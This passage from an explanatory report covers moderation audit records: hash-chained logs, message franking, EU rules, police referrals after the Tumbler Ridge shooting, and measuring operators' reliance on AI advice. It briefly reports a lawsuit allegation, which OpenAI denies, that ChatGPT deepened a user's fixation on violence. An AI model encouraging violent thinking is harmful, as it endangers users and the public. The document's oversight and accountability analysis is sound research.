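| Model | Threat classifier 5.2, which read message 24 only |
| Prompt | None, because this classifier doesn't use one |
| Policy | Threats 3.2, version of 1 September 2026 |
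| Score and threshold | 0.71; flags above 0.60 (threshold set 8) |
| Reason shown | "Is this an implied threat (3.2)? Read from message 9." |
| Operator | Reviewer 118, who answered "yes" before seeing the score |
| Operator's reason | Sender asked about the bus (11), was told to stop (17), then named the stop (24) |
| Times | Flagged 20:31:08, opened 20:57:12, answered 20:58:05, acted 20:58:21 |
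| Action | Contact blocked until 21:00 on 15 October; notice sent 20:59:21 |
| Later changes | Escalated 20:59:40; block expired 15 October; appeal received 12 January |

The entry needs a copy of the words, because a link to the live chat would show what the chat contains in January. Messenger users can edit a message for up to 15 minutes after sending it and, according to Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), can still report abuse in an edited message. The game company should likewise store every version of a message with its timestamp.

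The history row matters most for this appeal. If message 25 turns out to be a friendly reply, the entry shows that the operator decided without opening it. Companies can easily leave this field out. *Building defensible moderation at scale* (2026), by Checkstep, which sells moderation software, lists what a platform needs to reconstruct a decision: the content, the model, its score, the policy and rule, who decided and when, the rationale, and any appeals or revisions. The list doesn't include the surrounding conversation or what was on the screen. With only those fields, the appeal reviewer could not tell whether the operator had read sixteen messages or one.

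Even a full entry can't show that the operator read what was on the screen. The times give a hint, since 53 seconds is enough to read messages 9 to 24 and five seconds would not be. They would also show whether a decision recorded as human was only a single click.

Version numbers are useful only if someone can look up what they refer to. Checkstep divides a policy into the public text, the internal guidelines, and the rules that connect the policy to models and thresholds. Each of these can change independently, so each needs its own version number. The company can store each version once and refer to it from the entries. If a language model raised the flag or wrote a comment for the operator, the entry should also include the model's complete prompt, settings and output.

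The operator has to write down the reason when making the decision. A reason written later, by someone who has read the appeal, is a defence of the decision and may have little to do with how the operator made it.

The record takes little space when the content is text. At 20 kilobytes an entry, the looser queue's 10,890 flags a day would fill about 80 gigabytes a year. Video would take far more, so a company may have to keep only the part that the operator played.

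### Replaying a decision and running the model again

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that people use "replay" for two different things. To replay the decision about message 24, the tool loads the stored messages, reason and score and displays them as the operator saw them, without running any model. The other kind of replay runs the model again to show what the system would do with message 24 today, and the answer may differ even if nobody made a mistake in October.

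Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a second run can produce a different rationale or verdict. Turning off the random choice doesn't remove all the variation. Willison (2025) quotes research by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes most of what remains to changes in how busy the server is. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

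*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells code-editing models, reports that the lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Software that removes the effect of server load produced the same output every time, with about 34% overhead. A moderation company that rents its model usually can't install such software.

The model may also have changed. Providers retire old versions, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can change without notice, while prompts, connected tools and software packages change separately. The game company's classifier is more consistent than a language model, so version 5.2 should give message 24 very nearly 0.71 again. Version 5.3 might give it 0.58, which is below the threshold. That would be a reason to ask which version is better, but it wouldn't show that 5.2 had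 malfunctioned.

A company should therefore store the model's output and all the other data used to build the display. In ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recording system replayed AI agents' runs from stored model responses without calling a live model. But only two of ten runs that used outside tools could finish, because the system didn't substitute stored responses for the tools' live ones. A review tool would have the same gap if it stored the model's 0.71 but fetched the policy page and the sender's account details live.

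Running the model again is still useful as a test. Suppose a language model flagged a message as a threat, and an engineer gives the same version the same prompt 20 times. If only 11 of the runs return "threat", the original verdict was close to a coin toss, and the appeal reviewer should know that. The result should be added to the log as a new, dated entry and should never replace the original output.

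### How a hash chain reveals changes

A company with an embarrassing decision on file has a reason to alter the log. A *hash chain* makes this easier to detect. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software calculates from some data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of this kind for AI agents. For message 24, it would work as follows (real hashes are much longer than the ones here):

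1. The software writes entry 501, "flag raised, case 58213". It calculates a hash from the entry's number, its contents and the hash of entry 500. The result is a41f.
2. Entry 502 records the block. Its hash covers its own number and contents and also a41f, and comes to 7c02.
3. Entry 503 records the notice to the sender, and its hash covers 7c02.
4. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the first entry onwards and reports the first one that doesn't fit.

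If somebody later changes "blocked for a day" to "warned" in entry 502, that entry's hash will no longer match the 7c02 recorded in entry 503. Deleting entry 502 leaves a gap in the entry numbers.

Someone with full control of the database could change entry 502 and then recalculate every later hash, and the altered chain would pass the check. The company can guard against this by regularly sending its latest hash to an outsider, for example to an auditor every night. A rewritten chain would no longer contain the hash the auditor holds. The auditor's copy can also reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone can't. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), which covers AI assistants that can see a user's screen, passes its own check even when its last entries are missing or the whole log is empty. Entries written since the last nightly hash could still be changed or deleted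 without detection.

A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the review tool records "messages 9 to 24 read" whenever an operator closes a case, the chain will preserve that entry even if the operator never read those messages. Digital signatures show that the holder of a secret key approved a record, but as Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges, a key holder can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

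The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If a ban never reaches the log, it never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap in the numbering. Even software built to record everything can miss a lot. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system captured every expected call to a model but only about 65% of all the evidence it was supposed to capture, because it didn't yet record some kinds of events.

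### Checking the log against a second record

Comparing the log with a record from a different system can reveal missing entries. Zhao applies this to the firm that claims a person approves every email it sends. The mail server records outgoing emails, and a separate server records approvals. For one email, the AI system's log shows a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the approvals server has no matching approval. This one email disproves the claim if the approvals log is complete for the period.

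A moderation company can test the claim "a person reviews every permanent ban" in the same way. Suppose the game server closed 312 accounts in October, and the audit log has human decisions for 300 of them. If the log is complete, the company banned 12 people without review. If the log is missing a day's entries from that month, nobody knows whether a person reviewed those 12 bans. Zhao would have the company settle the details of such a claim before anyone looks at the records: which version of the policy, which period, which records count, who writes them, and what result would disprove the claim. Otherwise the company could decide afterwards that, for example, bans for spam don't count.

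If all 312 match, the comparison supports the claim that a person approved each ban. It can't show what that person understood.

### How a platform can verify an encrypted message

In a chat with *end-to-end encryption*, only the participants' devices can read the messages, so the company has no text to log until a user reports it. The report could be forged, since the recipient of message 24 could type a much worse threat and claim that the sender wrote it.

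Facebook's solution is *message franking*, named after the mark a post office stamps on a letter. The *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) explains how it uses HMAC, a keyed hash. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that nobody can calculate or check without a secret number.

1. The sender's device picks a long random number N and packs it into the message M. It calculates a tag, T = HMAC(N, M), then encrypts the message with N inside and sends it to Facebook with T alongside.
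2. Facebook can't read the message, and T reveals nothing about it to anyone without N. It adds the context (who is writing to whom, and when) and calculates a stamp with its own secret key K: R = HMAC(K, T and context). It forwards everything to the recipient.
3. The recipient's device decrypts the message, finds N, and recalculates T. If the result doesn't match, the device discards the message without showing it. Otherwise it stores the message, N, T, R and the context.
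4. To report the message, the recipient's device sends Facebook the message, N, R and the context. Facebook recalculates T, and then R. If R matches, the message came from that sender at that time.

If the recipient changes a single word, T changes and the stamp no longer matches, and the recipient can't make a new stamp without K. The check in step 3 protects the recipient too, because without it an abusive sender could attach a false tag and send threats that nobody could report. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) reports that Facebook's original design had a flaw that still allowed unreportable messages, and that later designs have strong security proofs.

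A valid stamp ties the message to a device and an account. It doesn't show who was holding the phone, and Facebook assumes in its analysis that the phone isn't infected with malware. Facebook deliberately designed the stamp so that outsiders, including the police, can't verify a report. This protects users if a private message leaks, but anyone who receives the case from Facebook has to trust the company that the report is genuine. Facebook also changes K periodically, so it can recheck an old report only if it has kept the old key.

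For a case like message 24, franking's main weakness is that it verifies one message at a time. Namavari and Ristenpart point out that a reporter can leave messages out without anyone noticing. In their example, Bob's reply is harmless as an answer to Alice's first message, but looks like mockery if she reports it with only her second message, which is about a loss. Timestamps don't show which message Bob was answering, because he may have written his reply before her second message reached him.

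Franking schemes have also generally covered only messages that the reporter received. Under such a scheme, the recipient of message 24 could prove that the sender named the bus stop, but could not prove having asked to be left alone, because the recipient wrote those requests, in messages 9 and 17.

Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the platform keep four counters for each two-person chat, counting the messages each person has sent and received. When a device receives a message and accepts it as valid, it notifies the platform, which issues a stamp with the current counts. Either person can then report any part of the chat, including their own messages. A report of messages 9, 17 and 24 would show the reviewer that 13 messages in between are missing, and that "leave me alone" had reached the sender's device before it sent message 24. An earlier proposal let the devices report the order,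 but a device could then misreport what it had already received.

The reviewer would know from the counters that 13 messages are missing, but not what they said, which is a reason to ask the recipient for them before imposing a long suspension.

### What EU law requires

Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a compliance firm's copy of part of the Digital Services Act, includes Article 17, which sets out what a statement of reasons must contain. If the content broke the platform's terms, the statement must cite the term and explain why the content is incompatible with it. It must also explain how to challenge the decision, and be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". A company that records only "Unsafe content (0.71)" would have to invent the explanation afterwards.

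Article 20 gives users at least six months from when the platform informs them of a decision to complain to the platform, free of charge. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too. According to Prighter, the platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and "non-arbitrary" manner. The Act doesn't let the platform decide complaints by automated means alone, so a person will need the record. The complaint rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they probably don't cover a two-person game chat. A company that also runs public forums may find it simpler to keep the same record for both.

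The lack of a usable record has affected how independent dispute bodies decide cases. Appeals Centre Europe made roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 7,378, or 72%, were default decisions for the user because the platform hadn't supplied the content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about these, but by the end of March it had been able to review the content and decide in fewer than 150.

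For a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last item that allegedly broke the rules. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, even though the user had supplied everything the platforms had agreed would identify it. In other cases they sent something else, such as the user's profile text. A company that links every suspension to its evidence by a case number shouldn't have this problem.

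The platforms may have lost cases they would have won if they had sent the missing content. In the suspension cases that the centre could review, it sided with the platform about 65% of the time. These cases may not be typical, since a platform has more reason to send content when it expects to win. A platform also loses little by not responding, because the centre's decisions aren't binding.

When content is missing from a case, the platform may still have a record of it. In October 2025, YouTube said it was withholding content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun to send content.

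The EU's AI Act sets its own rules on records only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee them be able to understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias, which is close to over-reliance. According to Zhao, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

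Annex III lists areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not content moderation, so an ordinary moderation classifier is probably not high-risk. If a company used AI to judge its operators' performance from the times in the audit log, however, that system could be high-risk, because it might count as monitoring workers, which the annex lists. Zhao notes that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

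### What to delete and who may look

European data protection law, however, lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. People can often ask the company to erase their data, though not when the company needs it for a legal claim. Most flags in the looser queue are false, so most of the private conversations in the log belong to people who broke no rule.

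Neither law sets a fixed period for keeping moderation records, but the appeal deadlines give a rough minimum. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about decisions up to six months old and takes up to three months to resolve one. A company that deletes the content within nine months may therefore be unable to answer a dispute. The periods below are one reasonable option.

| Record | Keep the text for | Keep afterwards |
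|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag that the operator dismissed | 30 days | Score, versions, decision and times |
| User report that the operator dismissed | One year | The same, and a fingerprint of the text |
| Restriction on a user | One year, or until any appeal ends | The same, and the rule applied |

The 30 days are the hardest to defend. If a sender attacks someone in the third month, the company can no longer find out what its operator saw and dismissed. For possible threats to life, a year may be justified despite the intrusion. (A report to a hotline can also oblige a company to preserve material, which the next section covers.)

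Deleting text from a hash chain would normally break it. To avoid this, the log in *aiAuthZ* calculates each entry's hash from the decision and a fingerprint of the content, and stores the encrypted content separately. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its integrity check. Account numbers should be in the erasable part from the start, because an entry that keeps them is still about an identifiable person.

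A plain hash of a short message can reveal what it says, because anyone who suspects the wording can hash their guess, such as "see you at the bus stop tomorrow", and compare the results. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, as in franking, and erase the number when it erases the text. It should give the number to anyone who legitimately holds a copy of the text, such as a dispute body, so they can still prove their copy is genuine.

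The log in *PerceptFence* goes further and stores only the decisions and some details about them, never the text. This prevents anyone from leaking a conversation from the log, but also makes it impossible to replay a decision from it. Such a log would suit dismissed spam flags, but would leave the sender of message 24 with no real appeal.

Software can remove some private details before it stores an entry. In a small test, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system removed all 14 types of planted passwords and access keys and left all nine harmless lookalikes in place. Passwords and keys have recognisable formats, but the illness that the recipient mentioned in message 3 does not. The simplest way to protect message 3 is to leave it out of the entry, since the operator never saw it.

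People should have access only to the parts of the record their task requires. An appeal reviewer needs the complete entry for one case, while an engineer comparing thresholds needs thousands of scores and outcomes but no conversations. Operators can read their own entries and add corrections. An administrator who can alter the database shouldn't also control the copy of the latest hash. Whenever someone opens an entry, the system should add a new entry recording who opened it and why.

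*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and lets the company disclose events individually. If the sender of message 24 took the case to an outside body, the company could release messages 9 to 24 and the operator's reason, with "Reviewer 118" in place of a name, without disclosing the rest of the log.

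## Passing a case to police, hotlines or schools

The operator has blocked the sender of message 24 and escalated the case. If a senior colleague decides to tell the police, the case goes to an officer who has never seen the game, can't open the review tool and doesn't know what "Threats 3.2" means. The officer needs to know who the two players are, where the bus stop is and when the sender might turn up. The officer may also want the original messages, since a summary is poor evidence in court.

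A mistake also does more harm than it would inside the game. The company can lift a block in seconds, but it can't undo a police visit to a family's home, and it may never learn what happened there.

If the company leaves out details, the police have to ask for them. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests from government agencies for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one case. These figures don't measure how often OpenAI refused, since a request can also fail for other reasons, such as the account not existing. Still, an officer who has one night to act can't count on getting the missing details in time.

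### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and brother, and five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for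 catching banned users had missed.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, the user described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided not to. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

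Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) draws on parts of the chat history and on three unnamed sources. It reports that the user later told ChatGPT she had been banned for naming a famous real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, though she claimed the scenario wasn't real. She went on discussing violence on the second account until the day of the shooting. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that it is still unknown whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account.

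Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits in California, alleging that OpenAI's leaders knew the user was planning a mass attack and that ChatGPT deepened her fixation on violence. OpenAI denies this.

O'Leary's letter describes OpenAI's threshold as imminent *planning*, while the spokeswoman described it as imminent *risk*. The difference matters because a person can be dangerous without planning anything in a chat. The reviewers may have applied the standard correctly under either version, since the attack came eight months later, at a school and not a mall, and so probably wasn't imminent in June 2025. Imminence is a poor test of whether to tell the police about a threat, though it is a good test of whether they need to hurry.

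The police also had information that OpenAI probably lacked. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. An officer who knew this might have taken the chats much more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers did. But the earlier visits hadn't prevented the attack, so we can't tell whether a referral would have.

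### What OpenAI changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its automated thresholds. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports asking when the criteria had changed, but OpenAI didn't say exactly.

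OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes two stages of human review. Trained reviewers first read the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, act on a violation, or escalate to a smaller group of investigators, who assess the risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The risk must still be imminent, but the user no longer has to state a date for it to qualify.

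Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. After O'Leary's letter, Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that he later asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

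Access to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's original chats has depended on who requested them. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said that every company had complied with its requests in the investigation (CityNews, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026). But British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI for information in February 2026 and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

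### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

As of the summer of 2025, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint, which relays a later Wall Street Journal story. Staff met that summer to work out criteria from about ten cases, and the investigations team argued for far more referrals. OpenAI now says it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

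The two figures may not count the same thing. The first comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources and the second from the company. One might count users and the other every report about them. As Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't break down the 200 by country, type of threat or outcome, or say how many users or conversations they came from.

Neither figure shows how many of the people referred would have hurt anyone. An increase this large probably means both that OpenAI now catches some dangerous users it used to miss and that it reports more harmless ones to the police. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it links to only two news reports as evidence.

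The company would also have to follow up cases it didn't refer. In one such case, a teenager in Texas had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities. Employees don't know of any violence by him since, according to Mint. This doesn't show that the decision was right, since someone can be a serious risk and never act.

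OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026. The most useful additions to the count would be how many cases the police thought worth investigating and how many visits turned up nothing. OpenAI can publish these figures only if the police share them.

### What makes a hotline report usable

US law leaves most decisions about reporting possible violence to the company, but online services must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. These reports go to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to the police.

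OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 a day, but the number of offenders may be lower. OpenAI explains in an earlier report that it may report the same user or image more than once, and that the total includes follow-up reports.

Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires the company to file a report, but most of the contents are "at the sole discretion of the provider". The first five rows below show the kinds of details the law lists as optional. The last row comes from the hotline's own form.

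| Detail | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Email address, username and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) | Ask the internet provider who the subscriber was |
| Date, time and time zone of the upload | Find the right subscriber, since IP addresses pass from one customer to another |
| Location | Send the report to the right police force |
| The file | Confirm that it's illegal and compare it with images of known victims |
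| The whole conversation | Judge whether a child is in danger now |
| Whether a person at the company viewed the file | Decide whether opening it requires a warrant |

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police, platform staff and hotline employees, for the Stanford study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that police receive far more reports than they can investigate and struggle to prioritize them. Two reports can look almost identical when only one would lead to a child who is being abused now. Many reports lack important details, partly because platforms don't put enough engineering work into filling in the reporting form. Some images are memes that people share widely as a joke or in outrage. The form lets platforms mark these, but they don't always do so.

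Who viewed the file matters because the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If an employee has already looked at an image, the police learn nothing new by opening it. If only software has scanned it, courts disagree on whether the police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered four images that Google's software had matched with known abuse material. Nobody at Google had opened the files, and the court held that the police should have got a warrant before opening them. Appeals courts in other regions had allowed such searches.

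In Wilson's case, someone had at least judged identical images before. A classifier for new material, like OpenAI's, can flag an image that no one at any company has judged, so the argument for opening it without a warrant is presumably weaker. Having an operator view the file before reporting it can save investigators a warrant application, but it exposes one more person to the image. The review tool should fill in the "viewed" field from its record of what the operator opened. If it ticked the box by default, a false entry could damage a prosecution.

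Companies must also preserve the contents of a report for a year. The requirement was 90 days until the REPORT Act became law in May 2024, and the material could be gone before an investigator reached the report. To comply, the software that deletes old text from the audit log has to skip anything the company has reported.

Preservation doesn't help if the company never recorded where the material came from. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the hotline had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data for training its AI models. Amazon said the data came from outside sources and it couldn't give further details. Fallon McNulty, who runs the hotline, called the reports "inactionable". Amazon said it would rather report too much than miss something, but investigators don't know whom to look for without the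 origin of a file. A company that collects training data should record the source of each file at the time of collection.

### False alarms that reached pupils

Companies such as Gaggle sell schools software that scans what pupils write in their school accounts and alerts staff to possible threats or self-harm. The staff know the pupils and can speak to them the same day, which should make mistakes easier to correct, but a false alarm can also reach a child within hours.

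An Associated Press investigation by Sharon Lurie (2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. The earlier messages made it fairly clear that she was joking, but they influenced the response less than the alert did.

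Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the software is meant to help adults step in before a problem needs the police, and that the school hadn't used it that way. But Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. A company that sends an alert to a school there may therefore be sending it to the police, so it should find out in advance what the recipient must do with the alert.

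Lurie also obtained figures from schools. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them, or about 800, to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. This is a lower rate of false alarms than in the looser queue described earlier, where eleven flags in twelve are false, but staff still got two or three a day. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases, about one alert in seven, in which a child was taken to hospital involuntarily for a psychiatric examination. The figure doesn't show how many of those children needed to go.

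### Referring early or holding back

Those who want earlier referrals argue that a company sees only part of a person's life. The police can check for guns, earlier threats and previous visits before anyone knows the date of an attack. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Solomon wrote after meeting OpenAI that a company's own review isn't enough when the public could be in danger. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) want Canada's planned online harms law to cover chatbots, so that companies would have legal duties in such cases.

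Threat assessment specialists also worry about what happens if nobody intervenes. Several told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning (*The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence*, 2026). One cautioned that individual cases don't prove the technology alone causes violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences.

One argument for restraint is that police referrals can harm people who aren't dangerous. OpenAI's legal team argued for more privacy for users, according to Mint, and the company said that police who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and their family. People who expect a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it can't encourage them to get help. Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI also didn't refer suicide cases to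 the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people wouldn't want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference between email and a chatbot in this respect. Geist (2026) would start by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalation and yearly counts of their disclosures to the authorities. If the published standards seemed too strict, the government could work on common ones. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that companies already hold very sensitive information and have wide discretion over it, and that compulsory sharing with the police would worsen existing concerns about surveillance.

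The comparison with email is less convincing for companies that already monitor chats. OpenAI's software had scanned the Tumbler Ridge chats and its staff had read them, so the remaining question was what to do about them. Geist's worry applies better to a law with a low threshold, because companies that risked a penalty for every missed case would probably monitor more and report almost anything.

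The rule for acting before review, from the section on quick controls, can also help decide when to refer a case to police. Suppose a serious attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken police visit. If a visit always prevented the attack, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying one out. If a visit prevented only one attack in ten, the threshold would be about 1 in 100. Both thresholds are far lower than "credible and imminent" suggests, which supports earlier referrals.

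With a threshold of 1 in 100, up to 99 of every 100 people near it would get a needless police visit, and the police would have less time for the one who warranted it. The right threshold depends heavily on what a referral leads to. If an officer first checks the records and perhaps phones a parent, the company can refer on weak evidence because a mistake does little harm. It needs much better evidence if the police always come to the door armed. A lower threshold makes most sense when a company has agreed with the police on a mild first step, which OpenAI could arrange through its promised contact in Canada.

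For message 24, the operator put the chance of a real threat at 30%. If one real threat in ten ends in a serious attack, the chance of an attack is 3%, three times the stricter threshold of 1%. The company should tell the police that night and say how uncertain it is about the threat.

### The referral for message 24

A duty officer should be able to understand the referral in a minute or two and find the evidence underneath. The company might send the following.

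| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Please check on the recipient before the morning bus; possible threat, not confirmed |
| People | Names, if known, email addresses, phone numbers and likely ages of both players, marked as verified or self-reported |
| Place | The bus named in message 9; the town suggested by the recipient's IP address, which may be wrong |
| Time | Message sent at 20:31:07 on 14 October 2026, with the time zone; "tomorrow" means 15 October |
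| Original material | Messages 9 to 30 as sent, with times and senders, and a hash so that the police can check the copy |
| Reasons for concern | Sender asked about the bus (11), was told to stop (17), then named the stop (24) |
| Reasons for doubt | The two talked calmly in 19 to 23; they may know each other; anything friendly in 25 to 30 |
| Action so far | Contact blocked until 21:00 on 15 October; the sender knows about the block |
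| Preservation | The company is keeping the full chat and account records |
| Contact | A named person who can answer the phone all night, and the case number |

The recipient's details may be more useful than the sender's. Identifying the sender from an IP address could take days, but the police can phone the recipient, or a parent, within minutes and ask who the other player is. The recipient may also be able to tell them immediately that the message was a joke.

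Someone at the company has to read messages 25 to 30 before sending this, because the operator never opened them. If message 25 is "ok, bring my charger", the company may have no reason to call the police.

The referral leaves out the 0.71, since an officer could easily read it as a 71% chance of an attack. It's enough to write that software flagged the message and a person then read the conversation. The referral also leaves out message 3, where the recipient may have mentioned an illness. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), a guide to its safety features, describes a similar limit for teenagers who may harm themselves. The company shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect them.

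For a chatbot conversation, the original material has to include the chatbot's replies. OpenAI cites two cases in support of its referrals. In one, a farmer in Brazil allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and that the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, the investigators couldn't tell from the material whether he had proposed the plans himself or was responding to a suggestion from the chatbot.

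## Testing whether the tool helps its operators

Suppose the game company gives its operators a new review screen with a reason code, the evidence and an AI recommendation. A month later they work faster, agree with the AI more often and say they like the screen. All of this could happen even if their decisions got worse.

### Why speed, agreement and satisfaction mislead

Operators can save time by accepting recommendations unread, so faster decisions are an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall. Timings can also make a tool look slower than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labelled texts with a language model's suggestions were no faster than people without them, and sometimes slower. But they also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. A company should stop timing when the operator decides, before asking anything else.

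Neither agreement nor satisfaction is a good guide to whether the tool helps, and agreement rises even when operators follow bad advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. A company that chose the display with the highest ratings might therefore reject the one that got operators to check the evidence.

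Accuracy is more useful, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that accuracy alone doesn't show whether people followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 16 measured accuracy.

### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose measuring these separately. Each person answers first, then sees the AI's advice and can change the answer.

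- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of those where they were right and the AI was wrong.

Cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice don't count, because nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

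Suppose operators judge 200 test items, and the AI is right on 160 of them. Alone, the operators are right on 120 of those and on 28 of the other 40. With advice, they correct 30 of their 40 mistakes where the AI is right, but keep only 14 of the 28 answers on which they were right and it was wrong. (Assume that they never change an answer the AI agrees with.)

| Correct answers | AI right (160 items) | AI wrong (40 items) | All 200 items |
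|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 120 | 28 | 148 (74%) |
| Operators with advice | 150 | 14 | 164 (82%) |

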